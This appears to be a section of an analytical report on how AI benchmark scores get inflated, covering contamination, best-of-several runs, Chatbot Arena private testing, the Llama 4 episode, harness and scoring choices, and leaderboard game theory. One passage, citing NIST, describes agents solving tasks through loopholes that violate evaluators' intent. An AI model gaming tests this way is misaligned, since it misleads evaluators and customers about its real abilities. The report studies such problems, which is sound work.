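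Another way to look for exposure is to compare a model's score on public questions with its score on similar questions that nobody outside has seen. The difference has three parts:

gap = (g_public − g_private) + d + noise,

where d is the number of points the model loses because the private questions are harder. Only the first part is inflation.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends matching the private questions to the public ones in difficulty. It cites a 2024 study that built a private counterpart to a public question-answering benchmark and required it to pass four statistical checks. Some of the 20 models tested scored higher on the public version, by as much as 16 points. These results may not carry over to large coding tasks.

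*MCP-Atlas* (2026) tests how well agents use software tools. Half of its 1,000 tasks are public, along with their reference solutions. Of the 20 models it tested, 19 scored higher on the public half. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* made a related comparison with 89 coding tasks. It repeated an earlier study in which Lo and Lo had changed each task's requirements or starting code and updated the tests to match.

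| Developer | Models | Tasks compared | Average gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 | 500 public, 500 private | 8.4 |
| Google | 4 | 500 public, 500 private | 5.2 |
| Anthropic | 6 | 500 public, 500 private | 4.8 |
| Open-source developers | 3 | 500 public, 500 private | 3.8 |
| DeepSeek (V4.1 Flash) | 1 | 89 original, 89 modified | 13.3 |
| Moonshot AI (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 1 | 89 original, 89 modified | 15.8 |

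The gaps in the first four rows are weaker evidence than they look. Suppose a benchmark's maintainers split 1,000 tasks at random into two halves and publish one. For a model that passes 70% of the tasks, the difference between its scores on the two halves has a standard error of about 2.9 points, so a gap of 5 points could mean that the public half happened to be easier. Testing 20 models doesn't help much, because they all take the same two halves.

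The differences between developers are more informative, since an easier public half should raise every model's score, though not necessarily by the same amount. Under a standard statistical model of test results, the extra difficulty that lowers one model from 50% on the public half to 42.6% on the private half would lower another from 90% only to 87%. *MCP-Atlas* reports that the gaps don't follow overall pass rates, which counts against difficulty alone as the explanation. OpenAI's models could still be weaker at whichever tools are more common in the private half. *MCP-Atlas* treats the gaps as a reason to investigate and doesn't claim that they show contamination.

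The gaps for DeepSeek and Kimi are too large to be chance, even with only 89 tasks. But they may partly reflect harder tasks, because changing a requirement can make a familiar problem more difficult for any model. The comparison has no baseline from a model known never to have seen the original tasks.

Some comparisons find no gap between public and private scores. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several mental skills, compared the two for 47 model configurations. The correlation was about 0.97, no model did noticeably better on the public questions, and the typical difference was smaller than the measurement error. Exposure to test questions evidently varies between benchmarks, so a result from coding or mathematics may not hold elsewhere.

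*Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) hid parts of questions and asked Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 to fill them in. All three filled in the missing parts correctly much less often for newly written questions about machine learning and finance than for questions from established benchmarks. This suggests that the models had memorized some of the older questions, although the hidden parts of those questions may also have been easier to guess.

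New questions don't stay unseen for long if the model can search the web during the test. In *Do LLMs cheat on benchmarks*, Reiter cites a study in which some models' scores fell by 15% when the researchers blocked Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmark datasets. He also argues, without offering data, that such findings do developers little harm, because a good score raises a company's valuation and academic criticism of the score doesn't lower it.

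Comparing scores on public and private questions reveals only inflation specific to the public questions, even if the two sets are perfectly matched. Training a model on the test task raises its scores on both sets, so the gap can be zero however large the inflation is. The close agreement between public and private scores in *GIM* therefore rules out widespread memorisation of its public questions, but not practice on questions of the same kind.

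## Choosing among noisy runs, settings and benchmarks

A developer can also raise its published scores without training the model further. It can run a test several times and publish the best result, pick the model version or test setup that scores highest, or run many benchmarks and advertise those on which the model did well. Each published number may be accurate, but readers don't see the results the developer left out.

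### What the best of several tries adds

Suppose a developer puts the same model through a test N times and publishes only the highest score. If luck varies independently from one try to the next and follows a normal distribution, the highest score will on average be

θ + e(N)σε,

where e(N) is the average maximum of N draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The table shows how many points this adds at three levels of noise.

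| Tries | e(N) | Gain, noise of 1 point | Gain, noise of 2 points | Gain, noise of 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.5 | 3.1 | 6.2 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 8.0 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 2.2 | 4.5 | 9.0 |

Most of the gain comes from the first few tries. With noise of 2 points, going from one try to ten adds 3.1 points, and going from ten to 27 adds only another 0.9.

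In the basic reputation model, a noisier test discouraged inflation because outsiders reacted less to the score. That still happens here, but it is partly offset because doubling the noise also doubles how much picking the best try adds to the score. If outsiders are initially uncertain by 4 points and don't suspect that the developer picked its best try, publishing the best of ten raises its reputation by 1.4 points when the noise is 1 point, 2.5 when it is 2, 3.1 when it is 4 and 2.5 when it is 8. The gain is largest when the noise equals outsiders' initial uncertainty. Most large benchmarks are less noisy than that, so reducing their noise further would reduce this kind of inflation.

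Trying again on the same benchmark changes only some of the noise, because the questions stay the same. A developer can't use repeated tries to benefit from luck in which questions the benchmark includes. When Bjarnason and colleagues ran agents on SWE-bench Verified ten times each, each agent's best and worst runs were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart. The best of ten runs is on average half that distance above the mean, so publishing only the best run would have added about 1 to 3 points to an agent's mean score.

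Outsiders who know that a score is the best of ten can subtract the expected 3.1 points. The corrected score is more precise than a single run, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points instead of 2, though the average of all ten would be more precise still, at 0.6 points. But a developer that tested only once would then score 3.1 points below what outsiders expected, just as a developer that refused to inflate fell short of expectations in the basic model.

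Outsiders usually don't know the number of tries. If half of all developers test once and the other half publish the best of 27 tries, scores are inflated by 4 points in the second group and not at all in the first. Inflation then varies across developers with a standard deviation of 2 points, as much as the noise in a single score.

### When the tries are different models

Developers often choose among versions of a model that they trained in slightly different ways. The version with the highest score is then probably better than average as well as luckier. If true capability varies across versions with standard deviation σv, the best of N scores is on average

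e(N)√(σv² + σε²)

above the mean. A share σv²/(σv² + σε²) of this gain is real, and the rest is luck.

With ten equally good versions and noise of 2 points, the developer gains 3.1 points, all from luck. If the versions' true capabilities also vary by 2 points, it gains 4.4 points, half of them real. If they vary by 4 points, it gains 6.9 points, of which 5.5 are real. Greater differences between versions make the published gain larger but the lucky part smaller. Customers who buy the chosen version get the real part.

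Some versions may also suit the test better without being more useful. On a preference arena, a version that writes longer answers may score higher every time because visitors like long answers. Retesting would remove the luck but not this advantage, which inflates the score unless customers also want longer answers.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena lets developers test unreleased models under anonymous names. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examines how much developers used this option and what they could gain from it. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, a company whose models compete on the leaderboard. The team combined data on 2 million head-to-head comparisons between models ("battles"), involving 243 models from 42 developers.

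To count private tests, they collected a random sample of about 5,800 battles between January and March 2025 and traced the anonymous models to their developers. On the main leaderboard, they attributed 27 to Meta, all in March, shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, and 10 to Google. Meta had another 16 on the leaderboard for models that handle images, for a total of 43. In its reply, Arena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed several of the study's claims but not these counts.

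How much the extra tries help is more controversial. Arena calculates ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, which estimates each model's strength from its results and the strength of its opponents. Ignoring ties, a model should win about 64% of its battles against a model rated 100 points lower, and about 51% against one rated 10 points lower. Singh and colleagues simulated a developer that submits many variants and keeps the best. They report a gain of about 50 points from 20 variants in one passage and about 100 points from 10 variants in another.

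Arena ran its own simulation, starting from real votes but submitting identical models. The best of 50 gained only about 11 points after 3,000 votes each. In its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena objects that the larger estimate depends on how much the simulated variants differ and mixes luck with real differences between models.

A rough calculation supports Arena's figure for luck alone. After n votes against equally strong opponents, a rating has a standard error of about 347/√n points, or 6.3 points at 3,000 votes. The best of 50 identical models would then gain 14 points, and the best of 27 would gain 13. To gain 50 points from 20 variants, a developer would need variants whose true ratings have a standard deviation of about 26 points. Most of the disagreement is therefore about whether to count the benefit of finding a variant that voters really prefer.

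The note also assumes that every model gets at least 3,000 votes, but Arena's later rules set a minimum of 1,000. At 1,000 votes, the standard error is 11 points and the best of 27 identical models would gain 22 points.

Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model without telling Arena. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, each with an error margin of about 21 points, and four other models ranked between them. The experiment shows how a developer could gain a few places by luck. It doesn't show that the ratings were faulty, because a 17-point difference could easily arise by chance. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. This 38-point difference is a little over twice its standard error, so some of it is probably real.

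Arena argues that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's purpose, and that any advantage from luck disappears as new votes come in. But it disappears slowly if Arena keeps the old votes. An 11-point bias after 3,000 votes would still be about 5 points after another 3,000, and by then journalists and customers may have stopped paying attention to the release. Even with many more votes, Arena wouldn't know whether customers would prefer the same variant for their own work.

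Private testing also gives developers training data, because they can see what visitors ask their models. Singh and colleagues found that submitting three variants instead of one raised the submitter's share of prompts from 5.9% to 19.4%. They also fine-tuned a model with and without arena data, keeping the amount of training fixed. Raising arena data from none to 70% of the mix increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from arena questions, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but brought little benefit on other tasks.

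Arena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses an AI model as the judge. ArenaHard results agree closely with arena ratings across ordinary models, but may agree less closely for a model trained specifically on arena data. The experiment is still good evidence that such training can raise a test score much more than it raises general performance.

The two sides also disagree about whether developers had equal access to private testing. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic laboratories and concluded that only some developers knew they could submit several. Arena says the same rules apply to everyone and that it published them in March 2024. However, it promised to state explicitly in future that all developers may test several variants, which suggests that the earlier rules were unclear about this.

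### How the arena's rules changed

Singh and colleagues recommended that Arena permanently publish the score of every variant it tests and limit how many a developer can test at once, for example to three. Arena planned a narrower remedy. If a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, Arena would mark the model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes.

By September, the published policy of LMArena (2025), as Arena was then called, applied a similar mark to any model tested anonymously before its release. The mark stays until the model has "enough" new votes, a number the policy doesn't specify.

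Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) added rules for models that appear on the leaderboard shortly before their general release. The developer must confirm in writing that the version on the arena is the one it will release, and Arena removes the model if the two versions differ. Developers also can't stop the test of a public model once it has begun, even if the early votes go badly.

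These rules make it harder to benefit from luck or to show one model and sell another. But developers can still test several private variants and withdraw any of them, and Arena shares those results only with the developer. Readers of a rating therefore don't know how many variants the developer tried. Requiring developers to register every submission would reveal that number.

### Llama 4 and the model nobody could download

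Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* introduced the new models on 5 April 2025 and advertised a rating of 1,417 on the arena for "an experimental chat version" of one of them, Llama 4 Maverick. According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, that rating put Maverick ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4o and slightly behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Users then noticed that the Maverick they could download behaved differently from the version on the arena. Interconnects' *Llama 4* criticised Meta for basing its main marketing claim on a model it hadn't released.

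The arena's operators responded within days. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), they wrote that Meta's interpretation of their policy "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters. They published more than 2,000 of the customised model's battles and added the downloadable version to the arena. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes the experimental version's answers as long, heavily formatted and full of emoticons.

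The downloadable version of Maverick did much worse. AIChief's *Meta's Maverick AI model ranks lower in chat benchmark* (2025), which repeats a TechCrunch report, says that by 11 April this version ranked below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

It is unclear how much Meta's 27 private tests contributed to the high rating, because Singh and colleagues couldn't see the private variants' scores. Meta may have picked the variant with the highest rating, or it may have chosen one for other reasons. The visible differences in style suggest that customisation mattered more than luck. Meta's announcement was accurate in a narrow sense, since it called the version experimental, but a customer could easily miss that word and take 1,417 as the rating of the model on offer.

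In January 2026, Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist to found a start-up, told the Financial Times that the "results were fudged a little bit". The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* and Branford and Kraft both paraphrase him as saying that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. He knew the company well but openly disagreed with its leadership. The arena episode fits his account, but it involved only one benchmark, and he didn't say which versions Meta had used for the others.

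Particle.news' *Yann LeCun Says Meta "Fudged" Llama 4 Benchmarks* reports that Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, had earlier blamed differences between cloud services when others couldn't reproduce the results. Those differences could explain why the downloadable model performed unevenly across services, but not the arena rating, which belonged to a different version.

Choosing which model version to report for each benchmark can raise scores even without noise. Suppose a chat version scores 75 on conversation and 65 on coding, while a general version scores 68 and 72. Both average 70. A developer that reports the chat version's conversation score and the general version's coding score can show 75 and 72, an average of 73.5 that neither version achieves. Repeating the tests with the same versions would reproduce both scores.

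### Harnesses and scoring rules

The harness can change a score far more than repeated tries can. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) gives two scores, published on the same day, for the same model on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles whose rules the model has to discover. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which treats all developers' models alike, and 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing what stays in the model's context during a long task. With 2 points of noise, no realistic number of tries would produce a 37-point gain.

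Whether the higher score is inflated depends on how customers use the model. Those who build on OpenAI's features may get performance close to the 99.9% result. The lower score is the better guide for customers with a different setup, who may not see similar performance. The clearest mistake would be to compare Astra's 99.9% with a rival's score from the standard harness, because the rival might also have done much better with software designed for it.

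A score raised by a favourable harness, unlike one raised by luck, stays high when others repeat the test with that harness. A successful replication therefore doesn't rule out that the developer tried five harnesses and published the best result. To check for this, replicators would have to use another reasonable harness, and even then they couldn't tell how many the developer had tried.

Evaluators also have to decide what counts as a success. NIST warns that agents with flexible tools, such as code execution or internet search, can solve a task in many ways its designers didn't intend. It considers a solution cheating if it violates the evaluator's intent, even if the model broke no explicit rule, because the score then no longer measures what it should. NIST adds that loopholes can make comparisons unfair to models that follow the intent of the instructions more closely.

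Suppose model A solves 60 of 100 tasks as intended and 15 through loopholes, and fails the other 25. Model B solves 65 as intended and fails 35. The evaluator can treat the loophole solutions in at least three ways:

| Scoring rule | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Count loophole solutions as successes | 75% | 65% |
| Count them as failures | 60% | 65% |
| Leave those tasks out | 71% | 65% |

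A leads by 10 points under the first rule and trails by 5 under the second. Leaving the tasks out still puts A ahead and is not a neutral compromise, because it assumes that A would have solved the omitted tasks honestly as often as it solved the rest. If each developer could choose its own rule, A's developer would count the loophole solutions, while B's would gain nothing from any of the three rules.

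In June 2026, METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, published three estimates of the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The estimates depended on the scoring rule, and METR didn't consider them robust. A developer that quoted only the longest would be reporting a genuine METR result, but readers wouldn't learn how much it depended on the rule.

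### Which benchmarks a developer advertises

A developer can mislead readers by choosing which benchmark results to show, even if it tests the model only once on each benchmark and always uses the same settings. Suppose it runs 20 benchmarks, each with independent noise of 2 points, and the model is equally strong on all of them relative to its rivals. If the developer advertises only the five best results, their average will be about 2.4 points too high.

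Developers have many benchmarks to choose from. Baack and colleagues found 231 in announcements from 2025, of which 146 (63.2%) were used by only one developer. The most popular, AIME 2025, which uses problems from an American mathematics competition, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements, and the fifteenth most popular appeared in 16%.

Much of this variety could have an innocent explanation. Developers sell different products, so a company with a coding agent needs different tests from one whose model describes images. About 28% of the benchmarks came out in 2025, including all 12 that test strategic planning, so developers couldn't have used them for earlier releases. And a developer that adds a feature may have to write the first test for it.

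Other findings fit less well with this explanation. Developers reported their own models' results on 36 benchmarks that they had helped create, and OpenAI highlighted ten that it had made itself. A company that writes its own test chooses the tasks as well as whether to publish the score. Developers also described the same benchmark in different ways. LiveCodeBench is a coding test, but only 53.7% of the announcements that featured it presented it as one. Others listed it under reasoning, and xAI once used it as evidence of "Cost-efficient Intelligence".

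Baack and colleagues conclude that developers use benchmarks more to tell a story about progress than to allow comparison. The inconsistent labels support this, but the 63.2% could result from different products alone. Measuring how much developers select for good results would require the scores they obtained but didn't advertise. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found no significant sign of selective reporting, but its test was indirect and can't replace those scores.

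Economists have a standard argument that when a developer doesn't mention a benchmark, readers should assume its model scored very badly. Suppose that models' scores are spread evenly between 50 and 90, that every developer has run the test, and that readers know this. If readers assumed that a silent developer had an average score of 70, every developer above 70 would publish. Readers would then realise that silent developers had scored between 50 and 70, or 60 on average, so developers above 60 would publish too. This continues until only a developer with the lowest possible score has no reason to publish.

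The argument fails if the developer may not have run the test. Readers then can't tell a bad result from no result, so a developer can conceal a bad result by not publishing it. The table shows what readers should conclude in the example when a developer publishes nothing, if developers publish whenever their score is higher than readers would otherwise assume.

| Chance that the developer ran the test | Readers' estimate of a silent developer's score |
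|---|---|
| 10% | 69.5 |
| 50% | 66.6 |
| 90% | 59.6 |
| 100% | 50 |

For most of the 146 benchmarks that only one developer used, the lack of scores from other developers therefore means very little. Those developers may never have run the test, and some may not have known about it. Even for AIME 2025, more than half of the announcements didn't mention a score. Baack and colleagues also left out model cards, the technical documents that developers publish alongside many models, so some of the missing scores may appear there.

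A missing score is more informative if the developer reported the same benchmark for its previous model, or if it sells the new model for the kind of work the benchmark tests. In either case, the developer has very probably run the test. It may have a good reason to leave the score out, such as OpenAI's finding that many tasks in SWE-bench Verified were faulty, but readers can expect it to give that reason. If the benchmark and the model are public, an independent evaluator such as Epoch AI can run the missing test.

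## Competing for leaderboard rank, and preparing every model equally

Readers of a leaderboard notice the order of the models before their scores. An extra 0.2 points lifts a model past a rival that leads it by 0.1, but doesn't change its rank if its nearest rivals are 5 points away. A developer whose model is just behind a rival's therefore has a strong reason to inflate its score, and the rival developer then has a reason to do the same.

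### A race that doesn't settle

Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, analyse this competition as a game. The evaluator first announces how it will test the models. The developers then decide, all at the same time, how much training to do specifically for the benchmark. They know how capable every model is, but the evaluator doesn't. A model with capability θ and benchmark-specific effort e scores v(θ, e), without any score noise, and its developer's payoff is

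R(rank) − c(e).

R(1) is the reward for first place, R(2) the reward for second place, and so on. The cost of effort, c(e), rises at least in proportion to effort.

Chen and colleagues make three assumptions about scores. Given the same effort, a more capable model scores higher than a less capable one. Each further unit of effort adds no more than the one before, and the score eventually levels off. Finally, the extra effort that a weaker model needs to match a stronger one doesn't shrink as the target score rises.

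They look for a pure equilibrium, in which each developer settles on one level of effort and none would gain by changing its own while the others keep theirs. They prove that in any such equilibrium, the models' scores follow the order of their capability. If a weaker model were ahead, the stronger model's developer could catch up with no more extra effort than the weaker model's developer was making to stay ahead, and if the higher place was worth that effort to one developer, it would be worth it to the other.

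They also prove that no developer makes any benchmark-specific effort in a pure equilibrium. The weakest model comes last whatever its developer does, so its developer makes no effort. The second-weakest model then keeps its rank without any effort, so its developer makes none either, and the same reasoning applies to each stronger model in turn.

But if nobody makes an effort, somebody may be tempted to overtake. Let e(r) be the effort that the model in place r needs to pass the one directly above it. Zero effort is an equilibrium only if

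c(e(r)) ≥ R(r − 1) − R(r)

for every place below the first. If overtaking costs less than the reward gap for even one pair of neighbours, the game has no pure equilibrium at all.

Suppose that without inflation, model A scores 72 and model B scores 70. Inflating a score by g points takes g²/2 units of effort, and first place is worth 10 units more than second. B's developer can take the lead by inflating slightly more than 2 points, which takes about 2 units of effort. A's developer can then retake it by inflating a fraction of a point. B's developer will not inflate by more than about 4.5 points, because the effort would exceed the value of winning, so A's developer can secure the lead by inflating 2.5 points. But once B's developer gives up, A's developer has no reason to inflate either, and when it stops, B can overtake again. If first place were worth only 1 unit more than second, B's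 developer would not inflate at all.

Developers race for rank because neighbouring places earn very different rewards, although Chen and colleagues in some passages blame rewards that are too flat. Developers compete for first place if only the winner gains anything, and for tenth if the top ten all gain equally. Rewards that decline gradually give developers little reason to overtake each other, but the evaluator doesn't control how customers and investors reward a rank. Overtaking also takes little effort when scores are close together, as they are on a benchmark that nearly all models pass or nearly all fail.

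Chen and colleagues infer that leaderboards fail mainly by keeping developers in a constant race rather than by settling on a wrong order. This holds only if each developer's choice is predictable. The example also has an equilibrium in which both developers choose at random how much to inflate. B's developer doesn't inflate 69% of the time and otherwise inflates by 2 to 4.5 points, while A's doesn't inflate 20% of the time and otherwise inflates by up to 2.5 points. The weaker model then finishes first about 21% of the time.

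### Giving every model the same training

Chen and colleagues propose tune-before-test as a remedy, in which the evaluator gives every model the same benchmark-specific training before scoring it. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues had used equal training to correct comparisons between finished models. Chen and colleagues ask how developers would behave if they knew in advance that the evaluator would train every model this way.

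After Δ units of common training, a model scores v(θ, Δ + e), where e is the effort its developer adds. The first units of training raise a score most, and every model now receives them from the evaluator. Chen and colleagues prove that the effort needed to overtake never falls as Δ rises. If enough common training makes that effort outweigh the reward for every pair of neighbours, the game has exactly one pure equilibrium, in which no developer trains for the benchmark and the models rank by capability. The evaluator has to pay for tuning every model, so it would choose the smallest Δ that achieves this.

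To see how much common training this might take, they trained models of different sizes from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family on Winogrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. Without common training, 18 extra steps for one of the models would have changed the ranking. After 500 common steps, the 7-billion-parameter model would have needed about 5,890 more steps to reach the 14-billion-parameter model's score of 91.0%. After 3,000 common steps, any change in the ranking would have taken at least 384,668 more steps, or about 3.1 million examples at eight per step.

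If the prize is small, a much shorter period of common training might be enough. Chen and colleagues estimate that if the reward gap is worth as much as 1,000 training steps, about four common steps would deter overtaking in the pair of models where it is hardest to prevent. They assumed the figure of 1,000 because they had no data on what a place on a leaderboard is worth.

### How far the Winogrande result carries

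Chen and colleagues estimated the figure of 384,668 extra steps without training a model for that long. They fitted a curve to each model's scores and calculated where the weaker model's curve would reach the stronger model's score. When that target is close to the weaker model's ceiling, the result is very sensitive to the estimate of the ceiling. On a curve of this type with a growth coefficient of 0.5, a ceiling 0.1 points above the target requires about 36 times as many steps as a ceiling 0.6 points above it. If the true ceiling is below the target, no amount of training is enough. The experiment is good evidence that common training makes overtaking much harder, but weak evidence of how many steps it would take.

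Training for many steps isn't necessarily expensive either. If each step took one second on a rented processor, 384,668 steps would take four and a half days, which a large developer could easily afford. New training examples might cost more than the computing.

In the experiment, Chen and colleagues used model size to represent capability and assumed that all the Qwen2.5 models were about equally prepared beforehand. Models from competing developers are often much closer in capability than models of very different sizes, so overtaking may be easier than the experiment suggests. Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment on eight other benchmarks and report that their assumptions largely held, with a few anomalies. On HellaSwag, no amount of further training let a smaller model catch up with a larger one, which they attribute to the differences in size.

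In the game, a developer's own training and the evaluator's training have the same effect. This is plausible for practice with a test's format, but much less so for memorised answers, because a model that has memorised the test keeps its advantage when every model practises on other questions. A developer's training methods may also achieve more than the evaluator's few thousand steps.

Chen and colleagues conclude that models would still rank by capability if the evaluator trained them until their scores levelled off. Their assumptions don't guarantee this, because two models of different capability could level off at the same score. On an easy benchmark, for example, many models might score close to 100%.

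The evaluator also needs to be able to train the models. Anyone can download and fine-tune an open-weight model, but a closed model stays on its developer's computers. The developer would have to hand it over or offer a fine-tuning service, and would still control how the service trained the model. Many of the most capable models are closed, so limited access is probably the main practical obstacle.

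Another obstacle is that many benchmarks publish only test questions, which leaves the evaluator with no data to train models on. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* avoids this by having models practise on the test questions themselves. This worked about as well as ordinary fine-tuning, was more stable on a reasoning benchmark and gave consistent results on held-out questions. The evaluator must still be able to train the model.

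Even a perfect tuned score wouldn't suit customers who use the model as sold, without tuning it further. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that tune-before-test can make it harder to distinguish what a model can already do from how well it learns during the evaluation.

### What luck does to the race

Chen and colleagues suggest that their scores can also be read as averages over noise. But a leaderboard ranks the scores models actually got, so luck can change the order. *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* (Lazear and Rosen, 1981) developed the standard model of such a contest, for workers whose pay depends on how their output ranks. It shows that if workers don't mind risk, pay by rank can produce the same efficient effort as pay by output.

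Suppose two scores have independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σε. A model whose expected score is d points behind finishes ahead with probability

Φ(−d/(√2σε)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The table shows by how many percentage points one more point of inflation raises this probability.

| Score noise σε (points) | Equal rivals | 2 points behind | 6 points behind |
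|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | 10 | less than 0.01 |
| 2 | 14 | 11 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 7 | 7 | 4.0 |
| 8 | 4 | 3 | 3.1 |

Raising the noise from 2 points to 4 halves the incentive for equal rivals to improve their scores, as in Haupt and colleagues' two-developer contest. For the developer of a model that is 6 points behind, the same increase more than doubles the incentive, because the model now has a realistic chance of winning and each extra point improves that chance. The incentive is strongest when the noise is about 0.7 times the gap. A more precise benchmark therefore intensifies the race between close rivals and discourages developers that are far behind.

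The leader has as much incentive to inflate its score as its pursuer, because an extra point improves either one's chance of finishing first by the same amount. If inflation takes both the same effort, they inflate equally and the average gap between them doesn't change. With noise of 2 points, A and B from the earlier example each inflate by 1.1 points. Neither gains by changing, so the race now has a pure equilibrium, but both developers waste some effort and B wrongly finishes first 24% of the time.

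When scores are noisy, tune-before-test would reduce inflation but not eliminate it. Suppose that common training raises both models' scores from around 70% to around 90%, halves the gap between them to 1 point, and makes a given amount of inflation take ten times as much effort. On a 500-question benchmark, the noise in each score falls from 2 points to 1.3. Each developer then inflates its score by only 0.2 points, but B's chance of finishing first rises from 24% to about 30%. An evaluator that tunes models may therefore need more questions to tell them apart.

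Adding tasks to a benchmark reduces the role of luck at the top of a leaderboard only slowly. According to *SOTA or Luck?* (2026), it takes about four times as many tasks to halve the average overstatement of the winner's score. The paper proposes correcting each score for the luck implied by its rank, and grouping models into tiers when the data can't separate them. If readers paid attention only to tiers, a developer would gain nothing by overtaking a rival in the same tier, though developers with models near the edge of a tier would still have a reason to compete.

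Developers can also enter several similar models and hope that one scores high by chance. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) analyses a rule under which each developer ranks its own models in advance. If a developer ranks model X above model Y, Y's published score can't be higher than X's, so near-copies of X no longer give the developer extra chances at a high rank.

The rule has a weakness when there are separate leaderboards for open models. A developer unlikely to win overall might want its open model to win among open ones. If it truthfully ranked a closed model higher, bad luck for the closed model would also lower the open model's standing, so the developer might reverse the order. The researchers therefore also consider a version that ignores the developer's ranking once there are enough votes to order two models confidently. With that many votes, near-copies bring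 little benefit anyway.

### When contamination can be detected

A developer that practises on similar tasks risks little, but one that trains on test questions could be found out. *Gaperon* includes this risk in its model of developers' incentives. If the others' average contamination level is k̄, a developer's payoff from a level k, above 0 and at most 1, is

m(k − k̄) − αk − βp(k) − F.

Here m is the value of an advantage in contamination, α is the harm contamination does to the model's other abilities, and F is a fixed cost of contaminating at all. The probability of detection, p(k), rises from 0 for a clean model to 1 for a model trained only on benchmark data, and β is the penalty for being detected.

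The rivals' average changes a developer's payoff by the same amount whatever the developer does, so it doesn't affect the choice. If m is no larger than α, nobody contaminates. If m is larger, a developer would increase k until the growing risk of detection cancels the remaining benefit, which happens when

βp′(k) = m − α.

All developers choose this level if the benefit also covers the fixed cost. Otherwise they all stay at zero.

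Suppose m is 3, α is 1, β is 4, F is 0.2 and the probability of detection is k². Every developer then chooses a contamination level of 0.25, and each ends up 0.7 worse off than if nobody had contaminated. If the penalty β doubles to 8, the best positive level falls to 0.125. The benefit at that level is also 0.125, which is less than the fixed cost of 0.2, so contamination stops. A moderate increase in the penalty can therefore have a large effect if contaminating has a fixed cost.

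Unlike Chen and colleagues' game, this one reaches a stable outcome, because payoffs change gradually with contamination instead of jumping when one model passes another. It also treats all developers as identical, so equal contamination does not change their ranking. In *Gaperon*'s training experiment, larger models gained more from contamination, which suggests that the ranking would change in practice.

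The Gaperon researchers think positive contamination is the more realistic case. In their view, developers currently gain more from leading on well-known benchmarks than from writing quality, and no method can identify mild contamination with much confidence. They didn't estimate any of the quantities in the model. Their best evidence is their own decision not to remove benchmark questions from their training data, but one research team's choice is weak evidence about large companies. They recommend better detection and tests on which contamination helps less.

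### How many datasets a developer would have to train on

Many leaderboards combine results from several datasets, and the rule for combining them affects how hard it is to reach first place. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* calculates the smallest number of datasets on which each model would need a perfect score to rank first on two leaderboards. One compares 22 models on MMLU, counting each of its 57 subjects as a separate dataset. The other compares 4,507 models on the 24 reasoning tasks in BIG-Bench Hard.

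The study compares four rules for ranking models: average score, median score, average win rate and pairwise majority. A model's average win rate is the share of models it matches or beats on each dataset, averaged over the datasets. Under pairwise majority, the top model has to match or beat each rival on at least half of the datasets. The table gives the number of datasets that the median model would need.

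| Rule | MMLU subjects | BIG-Bench Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Median score | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Pairwise majority | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
| Average win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

An average is easy to manipulate because a large gain on one dataset can make up for small deficits on many others. A model that trails by 3 points on average over 20 datasets needs 60 more points in total to catch up, and it can get them by going from 40% to 100% on its worst dataset. The win rate depends only on how many rivals the model beats on each dataset, so a model that already beats most of them on a dataset has little to gain from a perfect score there.

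The median model is far from first place, so these figures are a poor guide to the models that compete for it. On MMLU, two of the 21 models behind the leader could have taken first place with five subjects or fewer under the average score, and none could have under the win rate. On BIG-Bench Hard, about 44 models were within five tasks of first place under the average score and about 22 under the win rate.

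The study assumes that training on a dataset always produces a perfect score and never harms the model's other results, which makes manipulation look easier than it is. But it also makes manipulation look harder by counting each dataset separately. A developer that obtains the MMLU test gets all 57 subjects together, and practice with multiple-choice questions can raise scores on many subjects at once. The win rate protects best against a developer that can train on only a few datasets, for example because training on more would make detection more likely.

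The win rate also has drawbacks. A model's position can change when other models join or leave the leaderboard, even if its own scores stay the same, and small score differences can have a large effect on win rates. For these reasons, HELM, the evaluation project whose MMLU results the study used, chose average scores for a new leaderboard in 2025. Arena ratings can also depend on which other models take part. In *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026), adding ten copies of a well-chosen model typically moved another model up 1 to 7 places, with a maximum of 15.

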